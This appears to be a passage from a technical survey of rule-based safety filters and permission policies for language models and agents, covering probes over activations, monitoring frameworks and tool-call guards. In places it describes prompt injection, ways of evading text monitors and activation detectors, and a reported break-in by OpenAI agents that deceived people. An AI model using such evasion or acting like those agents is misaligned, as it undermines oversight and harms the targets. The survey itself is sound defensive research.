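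In general, if the threshold misses *k* of *n* harmful examples, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The same argument works for false alarms. To limit them to 0.1% of harmless outputs, a company needs at least 999 harmless examples and a threshold above all their scores. That threshold may miss most harmful outputs, because the guarantee covers only false alarms. The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the company could have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold whose error rate is above the limit. Stricter versions also limit this risk, but they need more examples.

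When a rule list has exceptions, lowering a shared threshold can increase the number of misses, although the simple method assumes that it never does. Suppose an output scores 0.9 for "names a dangerous pair" and 0.7 for the exception "only warns against mixing". At a threshold of 0.8, the exception does not hold, so the list blocks the output. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 makes the exception hold, so the list allows the output. A company can avoid this problem by first using separate data to fix the thresholds for the exceptions, and then adjusting only those for the blocking rules.

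### Readable rules with opaque conditions

The main objection to these systems is that the list is readable, but what a condition such as "Does the text threaten a group?" means in practice depends on a neural network. Girón and colleagues print model answers that illustrate the problem. For a text that called women worthless, the model answered "yes" to the question on slurs because it classified a coarse phrase as an epithet. Yet one of the examples in the prompts treats "trash", said of men, as an insult and not as a slur or epithet. For another text, which threatened one person with sexual violence, the model answered "yes" to Q7, which asks about harm to a group, but "no" to Q4, partly because the text was aimed at an individual.

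Small error rates also add up. Suppose that a list has five blocking conditions and that each is wrongly true for 2% of harmless outputs. If the errors are independent, the list blocks 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%, of harmless outputs. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, only about 1% of blocks are correct, even if the list blocks every harmful output. The share of harmless outputs blocked can range from 2%, if all five conditions are wrong on the same outputs, to 10%, if no two are ever wrong on the same output. To keep that share at 0.1% without relying on overlap, each condition can be wrong for only 0.02% of harmless outputs.

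A rule can reduce false alarms by requiring two conditions at once. The table assumes that each condition alone catches 90% of the harm, with independent errors:

| The rule blocks an output if | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| one condition holds | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| either of two conditions holds | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| both conditions hold | 81% | 0.04% | 67% |

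The precision in the last row is probably too high. When one model answers both questions about the same text, whatever caused an error on the first may also cause one on the second. If the model wrongly judges the second condition true for half of the outputs where it wrongly judged the first true, the false positive rate is 1% and the precision falls to about 7%. Asking the questions in separate calls, as Girón and colleagues do, keeps one answer from influencing the next, but it does not make the errors independent.

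One argument for learned conditions is that a company can test each one separately, which it can't do with a guard model that gives only a verdict. For example, people can label a thousand texts for whether they contain a threat and compare their labels with the model's answers. Labeling threats is easier than judging whether a text is harmful overall, and the comparison shows whether that condition needs better wording.

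There is little evidence yet on how well learned conditions pass such tests. Girón and colleagues report the accuracy of the whole classifier, but not how often the model answers each question correctly. One of their test sets, HateCheck, contains short cases written to test particular abilities, such as recognising text that argues against hate. These cases could test Q9 directly, but Girón and colleagues use them only to score the final verdict. Yang and colleagues score each rule separately, but against the final label. A high score shows that a rule is useful, but the model may still apply it differently from how a reader would.

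Kumar and colleagues provide more direct evidence, but for code that extracts facts. CLIPPER wrote functions that find values such as a patient's age or sodium level in medical notes, and they compared each result with a reference value. In the best setting, 96.1% of the returned values were correct, and the functions found 91.4% of the requested values. A similar function could find the dose of a medicine in a chatbot's answer. By contrast, deciding whether a text endorses what it quotes takes judgement, and the people who label the test may disagree.

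Testing conditions one by one also takes a lot of data when harm is rare. By the method Tuzhykov used, a company needs about 19,000 harmless examples with no false alarms to show that a condition is wrong for less than 0.02% of harmless outputs. That is five times as many as it needs to show that the whole list is wrong for less than 0.1%, though it can use the same examples for all five conditions. The company therefore still has to test the whole list, and the separate tests mainly help it find the cause of a failure. It has to repeat the separate tests whenever it changes the model that answers the questions, because a new model can answer the same questions differently.

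Code can check a condition without a language model judge when matching a pattern in the text is enough. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions that sorted the OpenAI agents' messages. Language models could have classified the messages directly, but the investigation had found that they tended to describe the OpenAI agents' reasoning and deception too charitably.

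## Rules over a model's internal activations

The conditions described so far test a text, and rephrasing the text can get it past many of them. A company that runs its own language model can also test the numbers the model computes while it writes. The company may be able to use these numbers to detect that the model is producing a threat, even if the threat is worded unusually or is in a language that nobody wrote rules for.

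### From activations to conditions

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a meaning a person could name, so a rule has to combine many of them to detect a concept.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to do this from labelled examples, such as activations from threatening and from harmless text. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation *a<sub>i</sub>* by a learned weight and adds up the results, and the condition is true if

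Σ *w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>* + *b* > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the operator chooses. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activations from a small number of features, chosen from many thousands. Many of these features respond to a single concept. A person can look at the texts that activate a feature, give it a name, and use "feature 4,711 is above 2.5" as a condition.

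With a probe, the company chooses the concept but has to collect examples of it. Researchers have already released large collections of features for some models, but these may not include the concept a policy needs. Both kinds of condition are learned, so a person can't tell what they detect just by reading the rules.

### GAVEL's cognitive elements

Detectors that read activations usually learn a whole category of misuse, such as hate speech, from examples. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such detectors also learn whatever else the examples have in common, and then flag harmless conversations about ethnic cultures. GAVEL instead detects 23 smaller "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, telling the user to click on something, or discussing taxes. People combine these elements into rules, which they can change without retraining anything.

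To train the detector for an element such as "threaten", GAVEL goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes 300 short texts that show the element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me."
2. The program asks the monitored model to think about making threats while it revises each text.
3. As the model writes its revision, the program records activations from the middle and later layers.
4. A small neural network learns to recognise the element from these recordings, along with the other 22.

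The instruction in step 2 matters because feeding the texts to the model without it gave weaker signals. The choice of activations matters too. GAVEL caught 95.5% of misuse on average when it used the outputs of the model's attention components, which relate each token to earlier ones, and 82.3% when it used another set of activations from the same layers. For racist content alone, the figures were 100% and 31%. The rule for racist content was the same both times, so reading it would not have revealed the difference.

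Each training text shows only one element, but the detector gives every element its own probability for each token, so several can be active at once. GAVEL then records which elements have appeared in the last *N* tokens. In the experiments, this window covered the whole conversation. The rule for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or clicking on harmful links) looks like this:

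refuse if the model is creating content **and** (it tells someone to click **or** to grant access **or** personal information comes up).

The paper also gives this rule as a formula, but where the readable rule has "grant", the formula has the element for telling someone to provide information. An auditor can find such a mistake by comparing the two versions, which is an advantage of explicit rules, but the mistake also shows that people can get even a four-part rule wrong.

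If the window covers the whole conversation, a rule can combine unrelated elements. The rule for tax scams requires a threat and the topic of taxation, so it fires if a user asks about a tax return and later asks for a story in which a villain threatens someone. A shorter window would avoid this, but the rule could then miss a scam that develops slowly.

### Results for nine kinds of misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics for each of nine kinds of misuse. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, with its false positive rate in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the detector does not flag. The activation classifier learned the nine categories directly from 9,000 harmful conversations. Llama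 Guard 4 is a guard model that reads the text.

| Misuse | GAVEL's rule in short | GAVEL | Activation classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | creates content; tells someone to click or provide something, or personal information comes up | 97% (0%) | 82% (35%) | 99% (0%) |
| Database attacks | writes a database query; its syntax is wrong | 94% (0%) | 97% (3%) | 89% (3%) |
| Feeding delusions | promotes conspiracies; is emotional, flattering or poses as human | 95% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 86% (1%) |
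| Anti-LGBTQ content | creates content on the topic; threatens or spreads hate | 100% (0%) | 98% (3%) | 99% (1%) |
| Election propaganda | creates content about electoral politics | 98% (2%) | 75% (12%) | 88% (7%) |
| Racism | creates content about ethnicity; threatens or spreads hate | 99% (0%) | 95% (2%) | 94% (7%) |
| Tax scams | threatens; taxation comes up | 92% (2%) | 99% (1%) | 99% (0%) |
| Romance scams | is emotional; builds trust or poses as human; asks for an action or mentions payment | 100% (0%) | 98% (0%) | 94% (3%) |
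| E-commerce scams | personal information and payment come up; asks for an action | 95% (0%) | 89% (0%) | 94% (4%) |
| Average | | 96% (0%) | 92% (7%) | 93% (3%) |

GAVEL has the best average, and its lead over the activation classifier comes mostly from phishing and election propaganda. It does worse than both other methods on tax scams. OpenAI's moderation service reached at least 99% on the two hate categories but only 50%, no better than guessing, on five others. General guard models may do badly on some categories because their policies don't forbid that content. For example, the election rule forbids any content about electoral politics, a restriction that some companies might not want.

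The false positive rates are less certain than they look. Other comparisons in the same paper give 4% and 14% for the e-commerce rule, at about the same recall. Even with no false alarms among 500 harmless conversations, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.7% by the method Tuzhykov used. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so detection may be easier here than with real users.

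The order reverses on conversations that the researchers did not generate for the test. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of a sample from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the activation classifier flagged 3%. On a sample of everyday dialogues, the rates were 0.8% and 0%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a false positive rate of 8.8% would mean that about 1% of GAVEL's flags were correct. Some of the rules are broad enough to explain the false positives. For example, a chatbot that drafts a job application with the applicant's address satisfies the phishing rule because it is creating content that contains personal information.

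GAVEL had a clear advantage when an attacker tried to mislead a monitor that reads text. GPT-4, told what to look for, caught 96% of the tax scams. When the researchers mixed in a lot of harmless chatter, it caught none, while GAVEL still caught 86%. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training texts were in English. But when the researchers told the model to reach its goal without being detected, GAVEL's recall on tax scams fell to 71%, compared with 91% for GPT-4. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who tries to keep the elements from becoming active.

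### Two GAVEL rules as a rule list

GAVEL's rules form a rule set. Every rule that fires triggers its own action, which can be to raise an alert, stop the model, replace its answer, or steer it by changing its activations. A company could put two of the rules in order like this:

1. If the model has made a threat and taxation has come up, stop it.
2. Otherwise, if it is creating content and has told someone to click or provide something, or personal information has come up, alert a person.
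3. Otherwise, let it continue.

Suppose the model drafts an e-mail that says "Pay your tax penalty through this link or face arrest." Both conditions are true, so the list stops the model. If the first two rules were swapped, the list would only raise an alert. GAVEL itself would stop the model and raise an alert, which is fine here because the two actions don't conflict.

Some rules call for conflicting actions. The conference slides for *GAVEL* (Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues, 2026) show four sample rules over numbered elements. The third steers the model if element 5 or 6 is present, and the fourth stops it if elements 1, 5 and 6 are all present. Whenever the fourth rule applies, the third does too. If a company used these as a rule list, applying only the first matching rule from the top, the fourth could never fire, so the company would have to put that more specific rule before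 the third.

### Rules that imitate a classifier

*J-Miner* instead starts with a language model already fine-tuned as a classifier, for example to recognise toxic comments, and looks for a short rule over the model's activations that reproduces the classifier's labels. The result is a surrogate, not a rule list. The classifier still makes the decisions, so the rule could mislead people in the same way as the lists in *Fairwashing*.

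Its conditions get their names from the model's own vocabulary. A method called the Jacobian lens translates the activations at each layer and token into a score for every word the model knows. A word counts as active in a text if it ranks among the top three at any of the inspected layers and tokens. The program excludes words such as "toxic" that would simply give away the label, along with words that are active in less than 3% of the training texts. It then ranks the rest by the gap

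Δ(*v*) = |*π*<sub>1</sub>(*v*) − *π*<sub>0</sub>(*v*)|,

where *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of texts with each label in which word *v* is active. If a word is active in 70% of the comments that the classifier calls toxic and 10% of the others, the gap is 0.6. A rule that uses only this word then agrees with the classifier on (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the comments, if both labels count equally.

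From the 16 words with the largest gaps, the program builds two kinds of rule. One is a formula that joins up to five literals with "and" and "or", where a literal requires a word to be active or not to be active. The other is a scorecard with a weight for each of the 16 words. The table shows their fidelity on texts that the program had not used for fitting, next to a scorecard over 16 words that literally occur in the text:

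| Task | Up to five literals | 16 internal words | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of posts | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

A scorecard with a single internal word reaches 76.7% on average, compared with about 54% for always giving the most common label. On the five tasks other than sarcasm, scorecards with 16 internal words reach 91.6%, while those with 32 literal words reach 74.6%.

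The names are easy to misread because fewer than 10% of the activations occur in a text that contains the named word. In one comment, "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless". When the researchers deleted those two words, the classifier no longer labeled the comment toxic, whereas deleting two random words did not change the label. The condition had detected something that affected the classifier's output, but a reader who saw only "hate" would probably look for the wrong thing. Similarly, "not *bad*" in one of these rules means only that "bad" never reached the top three, not that the text is good.

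Another experiment shows that a scorecard can have high fidelity even when its reasons are wrong. A small separate model was trained to predict from the text which of the 16 words would be active, and the same scorecard then used those predictions. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the small model got an average of 3.7 of the 16 words wrong per text. Extra training to match the classifier's verdicts raised fidelity to 93.3%, but also raised the average number of wrong words to 4.2. An auditor who looked only at fidelity would prefer the version with the less accurate explanations.

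### Language Model Security Modules

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a framework for the step between detecting a problem and blocking an answer. It is modelled on the part of Linux that lets administrators plug in security policies. An operator connects a set of probes or features and writes rules with thresholds, such as "if the cybercrime probe is above its threshold, refuse". A rule can only refuse a request or end the answer, so it cannot allow anything or cancel another rule.

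If several rules fire together, LMSM applies the first in the operator's declared order. LMSM is therefore a rule list whose default rule is "release the answer". As in RIPPER's two-label lists, the order mainly determines which rule is credited with the decision, and an exception cannot be written as a separate rule.

The operator also decides when to evaluate the rules. One option is to evaluate them once, after the first 64 tokens of the answer, using the prompt and those tokens. The other is to evaluate them after every token and act as soon as a value crosses its threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using probes they had trained for 15 kinds of forbidden content. The first three rows show how often a harmful prompt led to a harmful answer, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The last row shows how often the system refused harmless prompts that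 sound dangerous.

| Test set | No rules | Once, at token 64 | After every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 6.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| XSTest (false refusals) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

On XSTest, the single check at token 64 raised false refusals from 2 to about 8 in 250. Estimates of the remaining harm vary by judge, and HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of the answers as harmful without rules and 8.4% with the single check. The check also intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests, almost all of them open-ended. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, at most about 4% of its interventions would be correct.

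An output filter built on Llama Guard 3 made fewer false refusals on XSTest (1.1%) than the probes, but it let through more harmful outputs on HarmBench (3.3% compared with 1.7%, as judged by a third model). Using both cut harmful outputs to 0.5%, with false refusals at 3.3%. The two methods seem to miss partly different things, since the probes work while the model writes and the guard model checks the finished text.

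### What a single rule does

The same framework can run rules over released features, which nobody had trained for safety. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers took 15 of the 163,840 features of a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, and for Gemma-3-4B they took 15 of 262,144 sparse autoencoder features. From each group they made four rules for kinds of harm and two for copyrighted text. The table shows how often each harm rule fired on HarmBench prompts of its own kind and on the harmless prompts of XSTest:

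| Rule | Qwen, own kind | Qwen, harmless | Gemma, own kind | Gemma, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 58% | 3% | 52% | 1% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 2% | 90% | 9% |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 3% | 33% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 61% | 1% | 71% | 9% |

By itself, the cybercrime rule for Qwen cut harmful answers to cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%, with 2.7% false refusals on XSTest. The chemical and biological rule for Gemma cut harmful answers to chemical and biological prompts only from 46.3% to 25.9%. The rules' names are approximate here too, since Gemma's rule for illegal activity fired on 37% of the chemical and biological prompts, a higher share than for prompts about illegal activity.

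Each of these rules depends only on the highest value that its features reach during an answer. The researchers could therefore run the model once with all actions switched off and calculate what any of the 64 possible selections of the six rules would have released. For all six rules together, the calculated rates were within one percentage point of those from a real run. An operator who stores the 15 highest values for each answer could test new thresholds in the same way, without storing all the activations.

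Exact reproduction is harder because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the numbers. When Zhang and colleagues submitted prompts twice to the probe-based filters, the two copies got different verdicts in 0.8% to 6.3% of cases. A slower mode that removes this effect gave identical verdicts in all 5,964 pairs. An auditor who needs to reproduce a disputed verdict should therefore ask for the original measurements. LMSM logs the rule, the score, the threshold and the token at which the rule fired.

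Batching can also attach a measurement to the wrong user. When the researchers removed the safeguards against this in one test, the per-token filter released 878 HarmBench answers it would otherwise have refused. LMSM also refuses a request if a required measurement is missing, which is safer than RIPPER's treatment of missing values.

### Why a verdict can change while the model is writing

A filter that reads activations can act before an answer is complete. For a rule list this raises a problem, because the first matching rule may change as the text grows. Suppose that the household chatbot writes "Bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas, so never mix them," and a program applies the original four-rule list after every word:

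| Text so far | Conditions that are true | Rule that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleach" | 4 | 4 | allow |
| "Bleach and ammonia" | 2, 4 | 2 | block |
| "Bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas, so never mix" | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | allow |

A filter that acts on the first "block" stops this safety advice after three words. If the filter waits until the advice is complete, it allows it, but the user sees it later.

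Each condition in this list becomes true when a particular thing first appears and stays true from then on, so the deciding rule can only move up the list. If every rule before the default blocks, the verdict can change only once, from "allow" to "block". A filter can then block at the first match, because later text can't reverse the verdict, but "allow" isn't final until the answer is complete.

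Exceptions remove this guarantee. In the household list, "block" is final only if no warning phrase can still follow, but "allow" is final as soon as a warning phrase appears.

A condition that contains "not" has the same problem within a single rule. "Dangerous pair and not a warning phrase" is true after three words and false by the end, because "not" can only mean "not yet" until the answer is complete. If the filter checks only at token 64, it misses a warning at token 70. GAVEL's language allows "not", but none of its nine rules uses it, and LMSM has no "allow" rules. The two systems' results therefore provide little evidence of how well lists with exceptions would work on unfinished answers.

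LMSM avoids part of the problem by holding back the whole answer until the model has finished. A company that wants to show text as the model generates it could hold back only the part that a blocking rule has matched, for example until the end of the sentence, and then check the exceptions. An exception that matches later would have no effect, and the filter could not withdraw text that the user has already seen.

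With a shorter window or a running average, even a condition without "not" can become false again once a threat drops out of the window, so the program has to record that the rule fired.

Checking after every token also gives a condition more chances to be wrong. If a condition is wrongly true for 1 token in 100,000 and the errors are independent, it will be wrong at least once in about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Reducing that share to 0.1% requires an error rate of about 1 token in a million. A company should therefore set its thresholds on whole answers of realistic length, since a threshold that looks safe for single tokens may produce too many false alarms.

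## Ordered rules that allow or block an agent's actions

Many language models now work as agents, calling tools that read mail, edit files or transfer money. Another program executes each call, so the model writes it in a fixed format with a tool name and arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. This format lets a rule test whether the amount is above $1,000 without a trained model, so exact conditions work much better on tool calls than on free text. A rule list can also stop an action before it happens.

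### Ordering errors in firewalls

Network firewalls offer the longest practical experience with first-match rules. A firewall decides which data may pass between networks. Its rules test fields such as the sender's address and the destination, and in many firewalls the first matching rule decides. Al-Shaer and Hamed classified the ordering errors in such lists in 2004. Here are four of their classes, with examples from an office that has a guest network:

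| Class | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Block all traffic from guests | Allow guests to reach the printer | The later rule never fires |
| Generalisation | Allow guests to reach the printer | Block all traffic from guests | The earlier rule is an exception to the later one |
| Correlation | Allow anyone to reach the web server | Block all traffic from guests | Guests reach the web server, but would not if the rules were swapped |
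| Redundancy | Block all traffic from guests | Block guests from the payroll server | Deleting the later rule changes no verdict |

Generalisation is often deliberate, like the exception for warnings in the household list. A program can flag it but cannot determine whether the administrator intended it. Correlation is the hardest to notice, because both rules look sensible and fire regularly. A shadowed rule is easier to notice because the logs show that it never fires.

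### MetaPermit and the refund

Exact conditions are not enough to decide whether to allow every tool call. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which Eve poses as Alice and asks it to send Eve $1,500. The note is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads. Both transfers use the same tool and the same amount, so a fixed rule could distinguish them only with a list of everyone Alice might want to pay.

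Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a language model judge five attributes of each call: whether the user wants an action, how clear the request is, how risky the action is, whether the tool serves the request, and whether the arguments match it. A fixed rule list then turns these values into a verdict. The last two columns show which conditions hold for each transfer, up to the first match:

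| Rule | Condition | Verdict | To Eve | To Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user does not want an action | deny | no | no |
| 2 | The request is incomprehensible | deny | no | no |
| 3 | The tool does not serve the request | deny | no | no |
| 4 | The arguments do not match the request | deny | **yes** | no |
| 5 | The request is ambiguous and the risk is high | deny | | no |
| 6 | The tool is useful but not essential, and the risk is high | deny | | no |
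| 7 | The user wants an action, the arguments match, and the risk is low | allow | | no |
| 8 | The user wants an action, the arguments match, the request is clear, and the tool is essential | allow | | **yes** |
| 9 | Otherwise | deny | | |

Rule 4 blocks the transfer to Eve, and the program sends the agent the reason. The agent then proposes the transfer to Bob, which rule 8 allows.

The five attributes have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of values, few enough to check them all. The list allows eight of them. The first eight rules capture all 96 combinations, so the default rule never fires. If the program cannot read the model's answer, it substitutes cautious values, which rule 2 denies.

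Rules 1, 4, 5 and 6 are redundant in the firewall sense. Without them, the default rule would deny the same calls, because neither rule 7 nor rule 8 matches those calls. But these rules determine what the agent learns about a denial. In 70 test cases with denials, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they received a specific reason, 52.9% when they learned only that the call was denied, and 50.0% when they received no message. An auditor should therefore check what a redundant rule is for before deleting it.

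Ma, Hariri and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 attack cases with each of two models:

| Model | Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 26.49% | 62.37% |
| | MetaPermit | 0.00% | 50.13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 2.85% | 62.77% |
| | MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.92% |

The 0.08% comes from six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and the agent never carried out the attack. The effect on task completion is uneven. With Qwen, completion of office tasks rose from 65.2% to 77.1%, but completion of shopping tasks fell from 45.1% to 9.3%. The shopping tasks come from a newer test set that includes some useful third-party instructions the agent should follow.

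The researchers also asked the same models for a verdict directly. On a smaller sample, Qwen agents completed 29.25% of tasks with MetaPermit and 12.75% with direct verdicts, while attacks almost never succeeded with either. Some of the gain may come from the prompt and not from the rules. The MetaPermit prompt defines each attribute and warns that tool results may contain injected instructions. The printed prompt for direct verdicts does neither, although the paper says that only the output format differed.

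A fixed list also does not make the whole system consistent. In a test that repeated 50 decisions 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 21 decisions, compared with 16 for direct verdicts, a difference that could be due to chance. For the other 29, MetaPermit's verdict changed at least once because the model judged the attributes differently between runs.

MetaPermit assumes that the user means well. If a user clearly asks for something dangerous and the agent chooses the right tool and arguments, rule 8 allows the call even when the risk is high. The list protects users from outsiders, so a company that also wants to protect others from its users needs more rules.

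### RouteBR, CATP and SEAGENT

*Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteBR, a rule list for customer service at a financial institution. A language model proposes one of five services and, where needed, an item such as a fund. The program then checks its rules in order of priority, for situations such as an unverified identity or a missing permission. The first rule that matches determines whether the program asks for clarification, postpones the request, hands it to a person or rejects it. If none matches, the default passes the request on. In 23 of 320 test cases, more than one rule besides the default matched, so the order decided the outcome.

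The researchers compared RouteBR with the same model making the whole decision itself, with and without the rules in its prompt. They also built 40 pairs of cases in which the request stayed the same but one fact, such as a permission, changed:

| System | Correct outcome, 200 requests | Both cases correct, 40 pairs | Wrongly passed on, 166 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteBR | 97.5% | 37 | 0 |
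| Model with the rules | 95.5% | 40 | 1 |
| Model without the rules | 41.0% | 4 | 127 |

The difference between 97.5% and 95.5% is not statistically significant, and the model with the rules did better on the pairs. In the three pairs that RouteBR got wrong, its model had proposed the wrong service, but the program had applied the rules correctly. RouteBR's main advantage is that an auditor can recompute the decision from the stored proposal and facts without running the model again.

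The rules helped define the correct outcomes in this test, so it shows how faithfully each system followed the rules, but not whether the rules were good. The rules and permissions were invented for the study. The requests were reconstructions of typical cases, and the institution's engineers reviewed them.

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a program that checks the tool calls of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, against an ordered list of rules and applies the first rule that matches. Before it permits a call, the program stores the call, the verdict, the matched rule, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy in force. In eight tests that used the real agent software but had a script choose the calls, every allowed action ran and no denied action affected the files. The check added about 85 milliseconds per call.

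Zhou also examined what an auditor can conclude from a signed receipt for a decision and the log entry it refers to. The signature shows who signed the receipt, but not that the receipt matches the log. The first version of the checking program accepted receipts in which the verdict, the tool, the stated reason, the matched rule or the time differed from the log entry. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the program rejected all five kinds of mismatch. A matching receipt still does not prove that the agent's software carried out the action, and an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether someone deleted its newest entries.

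CATP's tests also show that exact conditions depend on the format of the call. A rule against writing to a protected folder blocked a test call in one agent's format but not in the other's. The second format had no separate field for the file path, so the condition failed and the default allowed the call. As with missing values in RIPPER, an early rule for incomplete calls would close this gap.

Some harm depends on where information came from, which the final tool call may not show. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAGENT, which labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes and tracks how information flows between them. Policies then specify which paths to allow, which to block, and when to ask the user. For example, guests in a smart home may be allowed to leave messages but not to open the front door.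 A rule to enforce this has to check the path that led to the call to open the door, because the call alone does not show whether it came from the owner's request or a guest's message.

None of the several kinds of attack tested succeeded against SEAGENT, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its permissions only when outside input prompts it to. Their results therefore provide little evidence about agents that exceed their permissions on their own.

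### First match or "deny wins"

Many of these policies contain both "allow" and "block" rules, so a company has to choose how they interact. Under "deny wins", any matching "block" rule blocks a call, regardless of the order of the rules. If no "block" rule matches, an "allow" rule can permit the call, and a default applies when no rule matches. Adding a "block" rule to such a policy therefore never permits a call that was previously blocked.

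In a rule list, an "allow" rule near the top can switch off a later block. Suppose that a coding agent follows these rules:

1. If the call reads a file in the project folder, allow it.
2. If the call reads a file that stores passwords, block it.
3. Otherwise, ask a person.

If the agent tries to read a password file in the project folder, the list allows the call, while "deny wins" blocks it. In general, a blocking rule added below existing rules can block only the calls that those rules don't already allow. The conflict between rules 1 and 2 is the correlation error from the firewall table, and someone who adds rule 2 without rereading rule 1 may not notice it.

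*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) deliberately puts such an "allow" rule first. Its input filter for small language models admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns. It then rejects any remaining request that matches a harmful pattern or sets off a trained attack detector, and admits the rest. The first rule reduces unnecessary refusals, but if a harmless pattern is too broad, it admits requests that the detector would have rejected. Under "deny wins", the rule would have no effect, because the filter already admits every request that no blocking rule matches.

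The choice makes little difference for several of the systems described above. MetaPermit puts every "deny" rule before its "allow" rules, so "deny wins" would give the same verdicts. Language Model Security Modules and the tested version of RouteBR have only refusals before their defaults, so the order determines only which refusal applies.

The drawback of "deny wins" is that exceptions have to be written into the blocking rules, as in RIPPER's two-label lists. A company can combine the two approaches by first listing blocks that nothing may override, then exceptions, then more general blocks. Adding a block to the first group can only make the list stricter, and the exceptions still override the general blocks.

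### AutoSpec learns from labelled traces

Agents and their tools change, so a policy that worked at first may later miss new dangers or block harmless work. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that revises existing rules using traces, which are records of an agent's actions that a person has labelled safe or unsafe. The rules form a rule set in which a single match marks the whole trace as unsafe, so their order does not matter.

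The conditions come from a library of 16 to 24 tests for each kind of agent, such as whether a command deletes files or a robot is near a stove. The program repeats these steps:

1. It applies the current rules to the labelled traces and collects the misses and false alarms.
2. A solver looks for the simplest combination of tests that holds for the misses but for none of the false alarms.
3. The program uses these tests to propose changes. It can add a test to a rule, add an exception, remove a test, or add a new rule.
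4. It tries each proposal on all the labelled traces and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, provided that it improves on the current rules. Ties go first to the more precise version and eventually to the one with fewer rules.

The second step uses inductive logic programming, so the program doesn't have to try every combination of tests and changes. Inductive logic programming is a family of methods, including Quinlan's FOIL, that learn logical rules from examples.

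In the paper's example, the first rule flags every script that makes a network call. It wrongly flags nine scripts that install software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. One theft of login details still gets through, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for scripts that read login details and contact an outside host. A reader can see both changes and the mistakes that led to them.

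The AutoSpec paper reports F1 scores of 0.980 for agents that run code and 0.933 for simulated household robots. It says the test traces were held out from training, but the published counts do not support this, because the robot results cover all 52 unsafe traces in that dataset. In the code results, the counts imply 38 unsafe traces for the other methods and 48 for AutoSpec, so the comparison between them is also unreliable.

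A separate experiment gives a better idea of how the rules do on new traces. AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was tested on the other 30%:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 100% | 91.7% | 0.957 |
| Household robot | 80.0% | 88.9% | 0.842 |

Both test sets are small. The robot figures are consistent with a test set of 30 traces, where the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 4 of 12 safe ones. A false positive rate of one third would make a robot nearly useless. The code rules raised no false alarms on about 30 safe traces, but their true false positive rate could still be around 10%. AutoSpec also chooses rule changes by their F1 score on data where about half of the traces are unsafe, so precision would be lower where unsafe actions are rare.

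Ma, Zhou and colleagues also asked ten people who develop or deploy machine-learning systems to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language model that classified traces and explained its decisions. Each participant saw four cases with the correct label and rated both methods from 1 to 5:

| Question | AutoSpec | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
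| How easy is it to improve the method? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| How much would you trust it in real use? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

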